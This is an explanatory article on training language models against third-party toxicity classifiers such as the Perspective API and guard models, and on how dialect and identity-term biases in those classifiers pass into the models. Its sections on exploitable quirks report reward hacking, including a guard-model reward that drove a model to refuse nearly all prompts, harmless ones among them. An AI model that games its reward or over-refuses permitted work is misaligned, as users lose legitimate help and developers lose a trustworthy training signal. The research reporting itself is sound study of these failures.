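# Inheriting the blind spots of third-party classifiers used as training rewards

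## How an outside classifier comes to reward a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers can change what it writes by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores often come from a classifier, a second program that assigns a label or a number to a text. Many teams use a classifier that someone else built, either downloading a published one or sending each text to another company's online service. These third-party classifiers make mistakes that their users often cannot explain or fix, and a language model trained on their scores may inherit those mistakes.

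The best-known example is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It has scored texts for toxicity since 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Teams use outside classifiers because a training run needs far more labels than human readers could provide, and because building a good classifier requires a large set of labelled texts, which few teams have. Guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, now do much of this work. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that can serve both as a reward and as a live filter.

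### Scores, thresholds and errors

Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, and many users pick a threshold, such as 0.5, above which a comment counts as toxic. The classifier can then flag a harmless text (a false positive) or pass a harmful one (a false negative). When Perspective launched, a reporter for Fortune (2017) typed in "life's a bitch" and got a very high toxicity score, which is a false positive. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective systematically misses hateful remarks that contain no hateful word and depend on what the reader already knows. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

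A classifier's random errors do limited damage in training because they largely cancel out over thousands of examples. A blind spot is a kind of text that the classifier regularly misjudges in the same way, so the errors it causes push the trained model in the same direction each time such text comes up.

### One round of reward training

Reward training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts and receives a score, called the reward, for each one. The model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing outputs. For language models, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which developers have trained on human preferences between responses. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that any other classification model can take its place, so the reward can come from a third-party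 classifier.

A round begins when the training program draws a prompt from a fixed collection. Work on toxicity mostly uses RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 set of about 100,000 English sentence openings from the web. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), for instance, used 85,000 of them for training. The policy then writes an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to an insult in one round and a harmless sentence in another.

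Next the training program sends the output to the classifier and converts the score into a reward. With Perspective, the simplest conversion is one minus the toxicity score, so a text scored 0.1 gets a reward of 0.9. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make outputs with higher rewards than usual more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The program then repeats the process with the next prompt.

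The update receives a single score for the whole output, with no indication of why the classifier gave it or which words were responsible. If a harmless sentence and an insult both score 0.6, the algorithm pushes the policy away from both equally. Lambert explains that this kind of training normally treats the entire output as one action, so a neutral word in a badly scored text loses probability along with the slur beside it. Over many rounds, the neutral word recovers if it also appears in well-scored texts, but not if the classifier marks down nearly every text that contains it.

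The last part of the round is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before reward training. Training as a whole then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible outputs, and β is a weight that the developers choose. Training programs commonly estimate the divergence token by token, as the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave the token minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference model would have given it. Suppose the policy now gives a certain word a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.1. The difference of the logarithms is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the word costs the policy about 0.14 of reward. A smaller β makes such departures cheaper and lets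 the reward change the policy more.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because, with the reward alone, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty applies equally to a departure that makes the text kinder and to one that merely suits a quirk of the classifier, so it limits the influence of the classifier's good judgements as well as its mistakes.

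Developers usually train a reward model on outputs from the model they are about to improve, whereas Perspective's developers trained it on comments that people had posted on online platforms. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which used Perspective as its reward for an experiment on toxicity, points out that none of the classifier's training texts came from the policy. As the policy changes, its writing may move further from the texts the classifier was trained on, so the scores used to train the policy become less reliable. A purpose-built reward model has the same problem to a smaller degree.

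### Filtering and steering with the same classifiers

Much of the evidence about inherited errors comes from two other uses of these classifiers and applies only partly to reward training.

Before there is any model to reward, developers filter the texts they plan to train on by running the classifier over them and dropping those that score above a threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested this with Perspective, with a threshold as strict as 0.05 in one case. The model then can't learn from texts that the classifier wrongly scored above the threshold. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, warned in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that harassers target some identities so often that removing toxic text can also remove too much ordinary discussion of those identities. The model may then be unable to talk about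 them.

In the other use, developers leave the finished model unchanged and apply a classifier while it writes. They can generate several outputs and keep the one with the best score. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a small reward model to score the most likely next tokens at each step, then raises the probability of those that score well. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as it appears, so the surrounding software can stop a response partway through.

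The uses differ in where the classifier's errors end up. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so detaching the classifier removes its errors. Filtering and reward training both put the errors into the weights, where they remain after the classifier is gone. But a filter makes one pass over texts that people wrote without regard to it, and no step searches for text that would fool it. In reward training, the policy's outputs shift in response to the score each round, and outputs that earn a high score through a quirk of the classifier become more frequent. A study of filtering can therefore show that a model picks up a classifier's bias, but it can show very little about exploiting the classifier, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

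Some methods, such as rejection sampling, fall in between. Developers generate several candidate outputs, use a reward model to select the best ones, and train the language model to imitate them. Lambert calls this the most basic technique of the family. The classifier's scores affect the language model's weights, but through a few rounds of selection at most.

### The Perspective API

Perspective began as a response to harassment. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews with several people on the project, traces it to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women whom the Gamergate campaign had targeted with abuse. For the early technical work, described in *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd-workers label more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and trained a classifier to spot personal attacks.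 By their measures, it did as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd-workers. But because crowd-workers' labels were also the standard, a classifier that repeated a misreading they shared would count as correct. Jigsaw later published a collection of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that 5,000 crowd-workers had rated for toxicity.

The service opened in February 2017 and was designed for newspapers. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, explains that a team at the *New York Times* was reading an average of 11,000 comments a day and that the paper could offer comments on only about a tenth of its articles. Publishers could use the scores to flag comments for a moderator, to warn commenters as they typed, or to let readers sort a discussion. Each of these uses involved a person. Rieder and Skop record that Jigsaw's documentation advised against fully automated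 moderation because such models always make some mistakes. Reward training uses the score to update the language model without a person checking it first.

At the launch, Nieman Lab reported Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The crowd-workers who labelled the training data needed only one of these two conditions. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read. Google's announcement and Conversation AI's project page did describe the score with an "or", but a developer who relied on the definition with "and" would expect a narrower classifier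 than the one Jigsaw trained.

"Life's a bitch", the phrase from the Fortune test, illustrates the gap between the definition and the labelling rule. It would drive hardly anyone out of a conversation, so it is harmless under the definition, but it contains a rude word, and a crowd-worker following the labelling rule could reasonably mark it toxic. This one example cannot show that the labelling rule produced the high score, because the word also occurs in many real insults and a classifier would learn that association under either rule. In both cases, rewarding a policy for low scores would discourage coarse language itself.

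Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the premise that toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds led users to spend less time there, which suggests that such posts keep some readers there while repelling others.

According to Jigsaw's documentation, which Rieder and Skop quote, a score expresses how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop stress that it does not express severity. VentureBeat described the same aim in its report on one of Jigsaw's data releases, for which 3 to 10 people rated each comment. A model trained on those ratings should predict the probability that an individual will find a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores do not track agreement among raters, because Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial set in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.8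 therefore does not mean that eight in ten readers would object. Reward training with the simple conversion nonetheless uses the scale as it is, and rewards the policy as much for lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.7 as for lowering one from 0.3 to 0.1.

Perspective also scores each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about who is speaking to whom. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scores only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit that the published documentation omits. Any text in a policy's output beyond that limit, roughly eighty or ninety English words, would have no effect on the reward.

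Perspective spread anyway. It was free, answered in about 100 milliseconds and covered 18 languages, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The speed matters a good deal for training, because Perspective could score one output for each of the 85,000 training prompts in *Beyond Sparse Rewards* in under two and a half hours, even one at a time. Hartmann and colleagues also credit the standing of Google and Wikimedia, documentation that was good by commercial standards, and habit, since researchers who wanted comparable results had to use Perspective once RealToxicityPrompts and other benchmarks had it built in. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had designed the tool for conversations between people and then saw the new use emerge. She said Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it to test their models' outputs and to reduce harmful training data.

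Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used or studied Perspective, followed up citations, and sorted the 241 papers they found by type of use.

| Type of use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare other toxicity or hate-speech detectors with | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement in computational social science | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |
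| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

The first author assigned the types by hand. A language model used as a cross-check chose the same type in about 80% of cases, and a person read the full paper when the two disagreed, so the totals are probably sound, though individual papers could belong under a different type. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* and *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* show that researchers have trained models on Perspective's score, but the survey doesn't show how many have, because it doesn't count reward training separately.

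### Biased scores, exploitable quirks and drift

Biased scores are systematic errors about certain people or their ways of speaking. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, the classifier rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Rieder and Skop explain that some groups attract so much abuse that the words for them appear mostly in toxic comments, so the classifier associates those words with abuse. Jigsaw added harmless texts containing such words to the training data, which helped with the words on its list but did not end the problem. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* includes a passage that describes a man as a proud and articulate member of the LGBT community, which Perspective scored at 0.52. If the reward were one minus the score, a policy that wrote this passage would receive about half the reward of one that wrote a text scored near zero.

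An exploitable quirk is a feature of the classifier that lets a poor output score well. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a clear case, which the Qwen team at Alibaba had expected and set up as a comparison. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 whenever the guard model judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal is nearly always safe, so refusing nearly always earns the reward. After training, the model's refusal rate with reasoning mode off rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Another guard model, WildGuard, rated 100% of its responses safe, up from 64.7%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts, which a model might rightly refuse, and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 134 of the harmless prompts. This could happen even if the guard model labelled every response correctly,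 because its label doesn't measure helpfulness.

Classifier drift is a change over time in the scores that a service gives to the same text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined drift in Perspective, which Jigsaw retrained from time to time, often without telling users. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary of the paper, the number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell by 49% when the researchers rescored the same sentences from 2020 with a later version of the service.

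Researchers who use the Perspective API only to measure toxicity can score old texts again after the API changes. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* did this in May and June 2023 to compare its method with earlier ones. It made an exception for PPO and Quark, because their models had been trained on Perspective's score, and training with the changed API would have produced different models. For these two methods, it used figures published in an earlier paper.

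## Testing the classifier on dialects

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Many African Americans speak it in at least some settings, and it is common on social media. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives Perspective's toxicity scores for two sentences. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as an inoffensive way of saying the same thing, scored 95%. If the reward is one minus the score, a policy receives 0.94 for the first sentence and 0.05 for the second.

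A team can look for such gaps before training. The test needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on a service whose owner reveals nothing about the model.

### The paired test

A paired test scores two texts that mean the same and differ only in dialect. Comparing separate collections of African American English (AAE) and mainstream texts is easier but less conclusive. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared separate collections using toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that it scored the AAE texts 1.8 times as toxic on average. Part of that gap may come from differences in topic between the two collections, which a paired test would eliminate.

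The pairs can come from people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) that crowd-workers had rewritten in mainstream English. The AAE in such a set is real, but tweets don't look much like chatbot output.

Software can convert any text into a dialect, including the kind of text the policy will write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) started from mainstream texts and applied ten grammatical rules of African American English (AAE), such as dropping "is" where AAE allows it, then ten more rules that respell words to match AAE pronunciation. Three AAE speakers had already checked the grammatical rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found each rule at least 91.4% accurate. The respelling did less well. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated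 it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

A language model can also convert text into a dialect. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 prompts for image generators into five dialects of English, and they acknowledge that no native speakers wrote or verified the results. In one example, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", which keeps the meaning but adds a mild swear word. That word alone may change a classifier's output.

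Speakers of the dialect are the best judges of whether the two texts in a pair mean the same thing. Automatic checks can cover the pairs that speakers don't have time to read. Kim and colleagues had a second language model translate every prompt back into mainstream English and compared the result with the original. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) describes a similar check. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The AAE tweets and their human rewrites had an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. But mainstream texts with about 5% of their characters replaced at random scored 0.956 against the originals. The measure can catch pairs whose meanings differ greatly, but it is too coarse to show that a rewrite has changed the tone.

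The table below works through the calculation for six harmless pairs. All the scores in it are invented.

| Mainstream English | AAE | Mainstream score | AAE score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is at work. | She at work. | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| They are usually late. | They be late. | 0.08 | 0.14 | +0.06 |
| He has already left. | He done left. | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| I don't have any money. | I ain't got no money. | 0.10 | 0.31 | +0.21 |
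| He was tired. | His ass was tired. | 0.07 | 0.82 | +0.75 |
| This damn car isn't starting. | This damn car ain't starting. | 0.55 | 0.61 | +0.06 |
| **Average** | | **0.148** | **0.343** | **+0.195** |

The mean score gap is 0.195. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 is one in six for the mainstream versions and two in six for the AAE versions, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Which figure matters more depends on the reward. If the reward is one minus the score, the mean gap is the average reward a policy loses by writing these sentences in AAE. If the reward is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, the policy loses reward only on the fifth pair, and the rise from 0.10 to 0.31 in the fourth has no effect.

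The fifth pair also accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total gap. Without it, the mean falls to 0.084. A tester should report pairs with a taboo word separately, because a classifier that penalises AAE grammar will penalise almost everything in the dialect, while one that reacts to a few words will penalise only texts that contain them.

Each reward model has its own scoring scale, so raw score gaps from different models can't be compared. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's d, which for paired texts is the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. It is about 0.7 in the invented table. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

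Harmful texts need to be tested the same way as harmless ones, because if the classifier catches fewer of them in AAE, a policy could get more reward by writing harmful content in that dialect. To compare how often the classifier flagged each version, Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where one version was flagged and the other wasn't. Suppose the classifier flags 40 texts only in AAE and 10 only in mainstream English. The test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if dialect made no difference.

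Kim and colleagues also controlled for unfamiliar spelling. They added random typos to the mainstream prompts until the embeddings had moved as far from the originals as those of the dialect versions, then scored the results. If typos raise the score as much as AAE does, the classifier is sensitive to unusual text in general. That matters for repairing the classifier, but a policy loses the same reward for writing AAE either way.

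### How researchers found the bias

Sap and colleagues first examined two sets of tweets that researchers were using to build classifiers. Crowd-workers had labelled the tweets, about 25,000 in one set and about 100,000 in the other, for offensive or abusive language. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on about 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

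They then trained a classifier on each set. The first wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, their term for the mainstream variety. For the second classifier's "abusive" label, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy would not have shown the problem, because the first classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Presumably this is because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier nearly always gave those tweets the same label.

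When Sap and colleagues applied the first classifier to 56 million other tweets, it gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a separate collection of tweets by users who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Neither comparison uses toxicity labels, so both rely on the paper's stated assumption that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

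Perspective scores collected in December 2018 showed the same tendency, but its strength varied widely. The correlation between AAE and toxicity was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled sets but only 0.056 in a random sample of 100,000 ordinary tweets. The labelled sets contain far more swearing and reclaimed slurs, which is where the scores diverge most. A weak correlation in the random sample is compatible with a severe penalty on the minority of tweets that contain such words. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) found that off-the-shelf scorers, including Perspective, still rated text with AAE expressions as more toxic.

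In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five labelled sets of tweets. They deliberately used simple classifiers that count words and short phrases, so that any bias would probably come from the data. They ran all five on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet set that Sap and colleagues also used labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive and 6.5% of the others. One trained on harassment data had a narrower gap, 3.2% against 2.3%. Only the racism label in one dataset was clearly applied more often to the white-aligned tweets, and the classifier hardly ever used that label for either group.

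The tweets were not paired, and the two groups differed widely in vocabulary. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. So Davidson and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing tweets that contained the same keyword. Most gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets with that form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet set labelled 57.8% of the AAE tweets hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with the word "bitch", the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Word choice therefore explains much of the bias, but probably not all of it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out other differences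 between the two groups of tweets, a limitation that later paired tests addressed.

### Misread dialect and skewed samples

The labels are one source of the bias. Annotators who don't speak AAE may mistake an ordinary phrase for an insult, and the classifier learns the mistake. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking separate groups of crowd-workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. For the AAE tweets, 42.5% of answers were "yes" in the first group, 33.1% in the second, and 30.1% in the third. With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average rating was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the other two.

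The experiment shows that annotation accounts for some of the bias. But along with the label, the workers received instructions saying that certain terms, including the "-ass" suffix, are harmless in AAE, and some may have just followed that guidance. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the workers answered significantly differently only if they had been given the information about race. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

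Labels depend on annotators' attitudes as well as their knowledge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a later study by Sap and other colleagues, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Choosing annotators for their politics may not be enough to prevent dialect bias. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, and the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

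Sampling can produce the bias even if every label is correct. Abuse is rare, so researchers who want enough examples search for tweets that contain words from a list of slurs and insults. Davidson and colleagues point out that AAE speakers on Twitter used some of the listed words more than other people did, so the search returned many AAE tweets, most of them containing those words. In the resulting training data, the dialect appears mostly alongside words that annotators mark as offensive, so a classifier can learn to treat other features of the dialect as signs of offence.

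Leaving a dialect out of the training data altogether is also harmful. Kim and colleagues trained a small text classifier only on mainstream English, and its false positive rate on the five dialects differed from its rate on mainstream English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When at least 1% of the training texts were in dialect, the average difference was under 0.2 points. Those dialect texts came from the same translation process as the test prompts, so a classifier would probably need more examples to handle real speech.

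As with the early Wikipedia classifier, measuring accuracy against the annotators' labels cannot reveal misreadings of AAE that the annotators shared. According to Sap and colleagues, Perspective's annotators judged texts without any information about who wrote them. The mean gap in a paired test can be calculated without toxicity labels, but to calculate the false-positive rate, someone has to decide which texts are harmless, and for AAE that should be someone who speaks it.

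### Moderation services and language models as judges

Kim and colleagues ran the most thorough recent paired test of moderation filters. They scored 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in mainstream English and in each of the five dialects, using OpenAI's moderation service and two open filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard. The table gives the share of prompts each filter flagged in mainstream English and in AAE.

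| Filter | Harmless, mainstream | Harmless, AAE | Harmful, mainstream | Harmful, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts when they were written in African American English (AAE). Typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount barely affected its false-positive rate, so it was reacting to something in the dialect. LatentGuard flagged more harmful prompts in AAE, which Kim and colleagues describe as over-flagging, although flagging a harmful prompt is correct. The problem is that its false-positive rate on harmless prompts also rose by 4.3 points, and typos alone produced about 3.1 of those points.

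OpenAI's service, by contrast, flagged almost no harmless prompts in either dialect, but it missed slightly more of the harmful ones in AAE. Typos accounted for a little over a third of these extra misses. If used as a reward, NSFW-T would push a policy away from harmless AAE, whereas OpenAI's service would penalise harmful content slightly less often when the policy wrote it in AAE.

A result for one dialect doesn't carry over to another. NSFW-T's false-positive rate rose by 28 points for Chicano English, stayed level for Indian English and fell by 7.5 points for Jamaican English. These figures come from picture descriptions, many of which are strings of phrases about lighting and lenses. A team training a chatbot would need pairs that resemble conversation.

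Large tests of commercial services have mostly examined blind spots other than dialect. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services, including Perspective, but focused on identity terms and veiled hate speech. They note that an earlier set of functional tests of Perspective had not covered dialects either.

Some teams ask a general language model to judge toxicity instead. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three such models on statements in 60 language varieties, including ten rule-generated English dialects. Dialect consistency, defined as 100% minus the average difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects, averaged 96% across the three models. This measure doesn't show the direction of errors. A judge can be equally accurate on two varieties while erring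 towards "toxic" in one and "harmless" in the other. Agreement with human ratings was only 49%, so there was ample room for such errors. A tester would need the mean gap, with its sign, to see their direction.

The format of the question can also change the result. Kondapally and colleagues had three language models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and aggression. The models rated the AAE versions less favourably when they saw each tweet alone, and the difference grew when they saw both versions side by side. These were trait ratings, not toxicity scores, but some reward training has a language model choose the better of two outputs, and testing such a judge on one text at a time could understate its bias.

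The findings about judges may also apply to guard models such as Qwen3Guard, but neither study tested one. A team that plans to use a guard model as a reward should therefore run its own pairs through it.

### Published reward models

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the preferred answer higher. They used rules to convert the prompts and answers to African American English, then compared the models' accuracy on the two versions.

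All 17 models were less accurate in AAE. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN, but in AAE it scored the answer with the PIN higher. With this loss of accuracy, a policy trained on AAE conversations would receive a less reliable reward, whichever dialect the reward model scores higher.

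Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of mainstream texts with those of their AAE versions. On the converted items, every model scored mainstream English higher, with medium to large effects (Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03). But on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly the same tweets that Kondapally and colleagues used, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

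The researchers attribute the discrepancy partly to the tweets, which are unlike chatbot answers and which they had to score with an empty prompt. The direction of the rewriting may also matter. The converted set pairs original mainstream text with AAE rewrites, while the tweet set pairs original AAE text with mainstream rewrites. In both sets, more models gave the higher score to the original than to the rewrite. Some of the large effect on converted text may therefore be a penalty for clumsy conversion, especially since the conversions got middling ratings for naturalness. A control with typos, like the one Kim and colleagues used, would help separate that penalty from a penalty for the dialect itself.

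Another experiment kept the prompt the same and varied the dialect of the answer. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored a mainstream answer above an AAE one, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85. They also scored mainstream answers higher when the prompt was mainstream. A policy that maximised these scores would answer in mainstream English whatever dialect the user wrote in. Some users may want that, although nobody has reason to want the lower accuracy. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

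Yang's results at first seem to contradict this. *The Dialect Tax* tests ten more recent reward models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems written in both dialects. Five models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, three scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no clear difference. With results pooled across the ten models, algorithm problems scored higher in mainstream English, and logic and planning problems scored higher in AAE. The effects were small, with Cohen's d no greater than 0.25 for any topic. Two reward models of the same size from the same developer scored opposite dialects higher, and they differed mainly in whether the underlying language model had already had instruction training.

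Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer identical, whereas Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer. Both results can be true, because a reward model can give lower scores to answers in AAE while its scores barely change when the question is in AAE. The studies also used different reward models and different kinds of text, and either could account for some of the disagreement.

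For reward training, the dialect of the answer matters more than that of the prompt, because the policy writes only the answer. If an AAE prompt lowers the score of every answer by the same amount, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt cancels out the reduction. A penalty on AAE in the answer remains, because it changes which answer scores highest.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that the bias depends on context rather than on individual words. The question is an odd choice, since a casual word may suit it better than "Calculate" does. Still, the result is a reason to test a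 reward model with whole answers on the topics that the training prompts cover, rather than with a list of dialect words.

Together, the two studies show that no single correction, such as a fixed bonus for answers in AAE, would suit every reward model. For some models and topics, the bonus would create a bias or enlarge one that already favoured AAE. A tester has to measure the exact model version the team will use. The test should include both human-written and converted pairs, because a gap that appears only in converted text may come from the conversion.

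None of these researchers trained a language model on the scores they tested, so the size of a gap is weak evidence of how far a policy would change. Reward training can make an output rarer only if the policy sometimes produces it. If the reference model never answers the training prompts in AAE, a gap of 0.2 might leave its writing unchanged, but the same gap could remove the dialect from a model that often uses it.

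## Testing the classifier on identity terms and other languages

An identity term is a word for a group of people, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Jigsaw's early classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because "gay" occurred mostly in abusive comments in its training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports how often identity terms appeared in that data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

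Those two figures give a rough idea of what the classifier learned. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The same calculation gives about 12% for "white", close to the overall share.

Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a five-word statement about oneself resembled abuse in its length as well as its vocabulary.

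### Template sentences and extra harmless text

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw measured the bias by inserting about 50 identity terms into sentence templates. "I hate all ___" is toxic whatever group fills the gap, and "___ people are just like everyone else" is harmless. The templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term went into the same templates, a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms themselves.

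To express the differences as one number, they calculated how far each term's false-positive rate (FPR) lay from the rate for all terms together, then added up the distances:

false-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR for the term|

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of all harmless sentences but 60% of those with "gay". The word "gay" then adds 0.5 to the sum. A sum of zero would mean the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences at the same rate for every term.

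To repair the classifier, Dixon and colleagues added harmless training text containing the terms that appeared disproportionately in toxic comments. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to lower each term's share of toxic examples to that of the whole dataset, and balanced short and long texts separately. Of 1,000 passages checked, 99.5% were harmless. They also trained a classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to see whether any extra text would have helped.

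| Measure | Original data | With targeted passages | With random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Sum of distances, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC barely changed, so the repair did not make the classifier worse at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, and the false-positive figure fell by 29%. A sum over about 50 terms cannot exceed 50, so the figures apparently add up Dixon and colleagues' ten training runs for each version. If so, a typical term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and about 10 points afterwards. The repair needed few new passages, less than 4% of the data, but it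 left most of the bias in place.

### Measures that need no threshold

A false-positive rate depends on a threshold, and a reward of one minus the score has none. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that compare the order of the scores instead. They divided the test texts into those that mention a particular group and the rest, which they called the background, and calculated three AUCs for each group:

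- The subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic texts that all mention the group.
- The BPSN AUC compares harmless texts that mention the group with toxic texts from the background. A low value means that harmless mentions of the group often outscore real abuse. The letters stand for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic.
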